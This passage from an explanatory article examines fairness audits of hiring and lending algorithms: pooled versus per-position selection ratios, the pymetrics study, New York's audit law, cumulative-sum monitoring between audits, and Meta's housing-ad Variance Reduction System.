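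| Warehouse job | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 900 of 2,000 (45%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 1.00 |

A pooled ratio can look acceptable even if every job disadvantages the same group. Suppose an employer selects 80% of group A's applicants and 60% of group B's for one job, and 40% and 30% for a more selective job. The ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's is 0.75 for both jobs. If group A's applicants split evenly between the jobs but 80% of group B's apply to the less selective one, the overall rates are 60% and 54%, and the pooled ratio is 0.90.

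The study's data end before New York's Local Law 144 took effect, so it did not test audits under that law. News reports said it showed that hiring tools pass audits while discriminating, which is roughly right about the method, where a "pass" meant a pooled ratio above 0.8. However, the example in the city's rule merges records from several employers in the same way, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure each position separately.

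The study also suggests that checks during development may not prevent adverse impact in use. pymetrics said it tried to remove bias from each model before release, and outside researchers it funded had confirmed that seven of its models were constrained to avoid adverse impact in training. Some of its models still had adverse impact on real applicants.

The study can't show that any employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, and didn't know whether a less discriminatory model was available. Only 40% of applicants gave their race, and the researchers skipped positions where fewer than 30 did, so they think they undercounted the problem.

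They also found that some people were rejected for every position they applied to, a harm that no single employer's audit could detect. Of people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected by the vendor's models for all four. If each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the average rate, only about 3% would have been rejected for all four. Some employers shared a model, so a person rejected by one of them would be assessed by the same model when applying to another.

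An employer can't assume that its vendor's audit will protect it in court. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, says in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) that "the legal exposure sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor". Vendors may be exposed too. In a case against the software company Workday, a federal judge has ruled that the company can be treated as an employer under federal anti-discrimination law because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do themselves.

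### Monitoring between audits

The simplest form of monitoring repeats the audit on each new batch, or window, of decisions. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, for example, recalculates bias measures on a schedule and raises an alert if the confidence interval for a window falls outside the permitted range. Because this method judges each window alone, it can miss a moderate gap that persists.

If the invented lender's 3,000 applicants arrive evenly over a year, each quarter has 500 from group A and 250 from group B, and the measured gap in approval rates has a standard error of about 3.9 percentage points. Suppose the lender wants a gap of at most 10 points, but the true gap rises to 15. A typical confidence interval would then run from 7 to 23 points. A test that raises an alert only when the whole interval is above 10 would miss the problem in about three out of four quarters.

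A cumulative sum adds up the excess from one period to the next. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* proposes a version that it tried only on simulated drift:

$$S_t=\max(0,\ S_{t-1}+\text{gap}_t-0.11)$$

The sum $S$ starts at zero, and each period adds the measured gap minus 0.11. The 0.11 is the permitted gap of 0.10 plus 0.01 of slack, so that trivial excesses don't accumulate. The alert comes when $S$ passes 0.10. A steady gap of 0.15 adds 0.04 each period, so $S$ goes from 0.04 to 0.08 to 0.12, and the alert comes in the third period.

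| Steady gap | Change in the sum each period | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | None (it stays at zero) | Never |
| 0.12 | +0.01 | Period 11 |
| 0.15 | +0.04 | Period 3 |
| 0.25 | +0.14 | Period 1 |

A period with a small gap lowers the sum, but the sum can't go below zero, so a year of small gaps can't build up a negative total that would delay the next alert.

The table assumes that the lender measures the gap exactly. With real samples, chance can push the sum past 0.10 even when nothing is wrong. If the true gap is 0.10 and the lender measures it quarterly, a standard approximation gives a false alarm about every 30 quarters. If the lender applies the same rule monthly, a steady gap of 0.15 triggers an alert after about three months instead of nine, but the smaller samples produce a false alarm roughly every nine months. The lender should choose an alert threshold that suits its own sample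 sizes instead of copying 0.10.

Repeating a test on each new window of data raises the chance of a false alarm, just as comparing many groups does. If each monthly test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the lender has a 46% chance of at least one in a year, and staff may start to ignore the alerts.

Bommasani and colleagues tested hundreds of positions and used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results flagged. The analyst ranks the tests from smallest to largest p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if only chance were at work. With 100 tests and a limit of 5%, the analyst finds the last test whose p-value is no more than 0.0005 times its rank, then flags it and every test before it. The correction reduced the number of positions flagged for Black applicants from 136 to 82.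 The researchers note that the uncorrected list may still matter legally, because a regulator can choose which positions to investigate.

### Small groups, missing answers and late outcomes

Any rule based on the gap between the highest and lowest rates can raise false alarms when groups are small, because chance creates a gap even when the true rates are equal. Suppose there are ten groups of 50 applicants, and every applicant has a 50% chance of approval. The highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about 22 percentage points on average, enough to set off the cumulative-sum alert in the first period. The lender could combine several quarters of data for small groups or compare each group with everyone else, but it would then take longer to notice a real problem.

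When many applicants don't state their race, a change in who answers can look like a change in the model. Suppose half of group B's applicants state their race, and the lender approves 60% of those who do and 40% of those who don't. The lender measures an approval rate of 60% for group B, but the true rate is 50%. If it then words the question better and everyone answers, the measured rate drops to 50% even though no decision has changed. The lender should therefore track the share of missing answers alongside the gap in approval rates.

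Approval rates are available immediately, but the lender doesn't learn who repaid until years later, and defaults tend to show up before full repayments. Suppose 300 of group B's 375 borrowers will eventually repay and 75 will default. After a year, 45 may have defaulted and only 15 repaid early. The repayment rate among finished loans would then be 25%, although the final rate will be 80%. It is fairer to compare loans of the same age, for example by the share of each group's borrowers who are two months behind on payments after six months. Late payments give an earlier warning, but they predict default imperfectly and may predict it better for one group than another.

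### A model that keeps changing

An annual audit can be out of date because the model has changed since. New York doesn't require the published audit summary to include a version number, so Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed between its 2023 and 2024 audits.

Ajarra and Basu (2026) studied how to audit a model for equal selection rates when its owner may keep updating it. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, they worked out how many labelled records the auditor needs and which updates leave equal selection rates intact. For example, if an update approves ten people in group B who were previously refused and refuses ten who were previously approved, the outcome changes for those twenty people but the group's selection rate stays the same.

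A lender can also limit how many decisions an update reverses. If a new version reverses at most 1.5% of the decisions in each group, each group's approval rate can move by at most 1.5 points, and the gap between two groups by at most 3. If the last audit found a gap of 7 points, the gap among the applicants in that audit can't exceed 10. The lender can check the share of reversed decisions by running both versions on the same past applications, without waiting to see who repays.

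Auditors need far fewer applicants if they reuse old applications to test each new version of a model. Measuring a gap in approval rates to within 2 points takes about 4,800 new applicants in each group if the rates are near 50%, so testing ten new versions a year this way would take 48,000 per group. But an owner who knows which applications the auditor reuses can adjust each update until it looks fair on them. The auditor should keep at least some of the test applications secret and replace them from time to time.

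### Meta's housing ads

In June 2022 the Justice Department accused Meta of using algorithms that considered race, sex and other protected characteristics in deciding who saw housing ads, and the two sides settled. Meta then built the Variance Reduction System, which goes beyond monitoring by correcting gaps in ad delivery as they appear. The company began using it for housing ads in January 2023.

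Once enough people have seen an ad, the system compares them with the eligible audience, meaning the users who fit the advertiser's targeting choices. If women make up half the eligible audience but only 38% of viewers so far, the difference, or variance, is 12 percentage points. The system then changes how strongly the ad competes for space, to bring later viewers closer to the eligible mix. It uses group totals and estimates race from surnames and locations with a version of BISG that adds noise for privacy.

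The settlement required the variance to be at most 10% by the end of 2023 for 91.7% of the covered housing ads when Meta compared the sexes, and for 81.0% when it compared estimated racial and ethnic groups. The consulting firm Guidehouse was to verify the results. Because each ad counts separately toward these targets, ads shown mostly to men can't cancel out ads shown mostly to women, as they could in a pooled audit.

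The targets didn't limit the variance of the remaining ads, and they measured the mix of viewers but not their number. Meta could therefore meet them while showing an ad to fewer people, and the 2025 external evaluation did find reduced reach. The settlement was also temporary, with court oversight due to end on 27 June 2026. A company can keep such a system running after oversight ends, but outsiders lose the agreed targets and the independent check unless something replaces them.

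### False assurance or a public record

The case against audits is strongest when companies present them as certificates. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but Gerchick and colleagues found that the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. An auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though race or sex was missing for most of the people assessed. An employer that reads such a report may stop looking for problems, which may leave it worse off than an employer that knows it has no evidence.

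But outsiders could identify these failures only because the law made employers publish some information. The Comptroller found the 17 potential problems by reading public reports, and more than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected included a ratio that an employer would probably have preferred to keep private. Without such a law, researchers depend on vendors to share data voluntarily. Bommasani and colleagues got their data because pymetrics agreed to share it, and they worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing theirs.

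Changing what employers publish could remove much of the false assurance. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public repository, a standard format, a version number for each tool, and a ban on overwriting old reports. Reporting results separately for each position would address the pooling problem. These changes would make the audits more informative, but also more useful to people suing the employer, so more employers might decide that the law doesn't cover their tools. New York would need to narrow employers' discretion to decide this and look for missing audits as well as bad ones.
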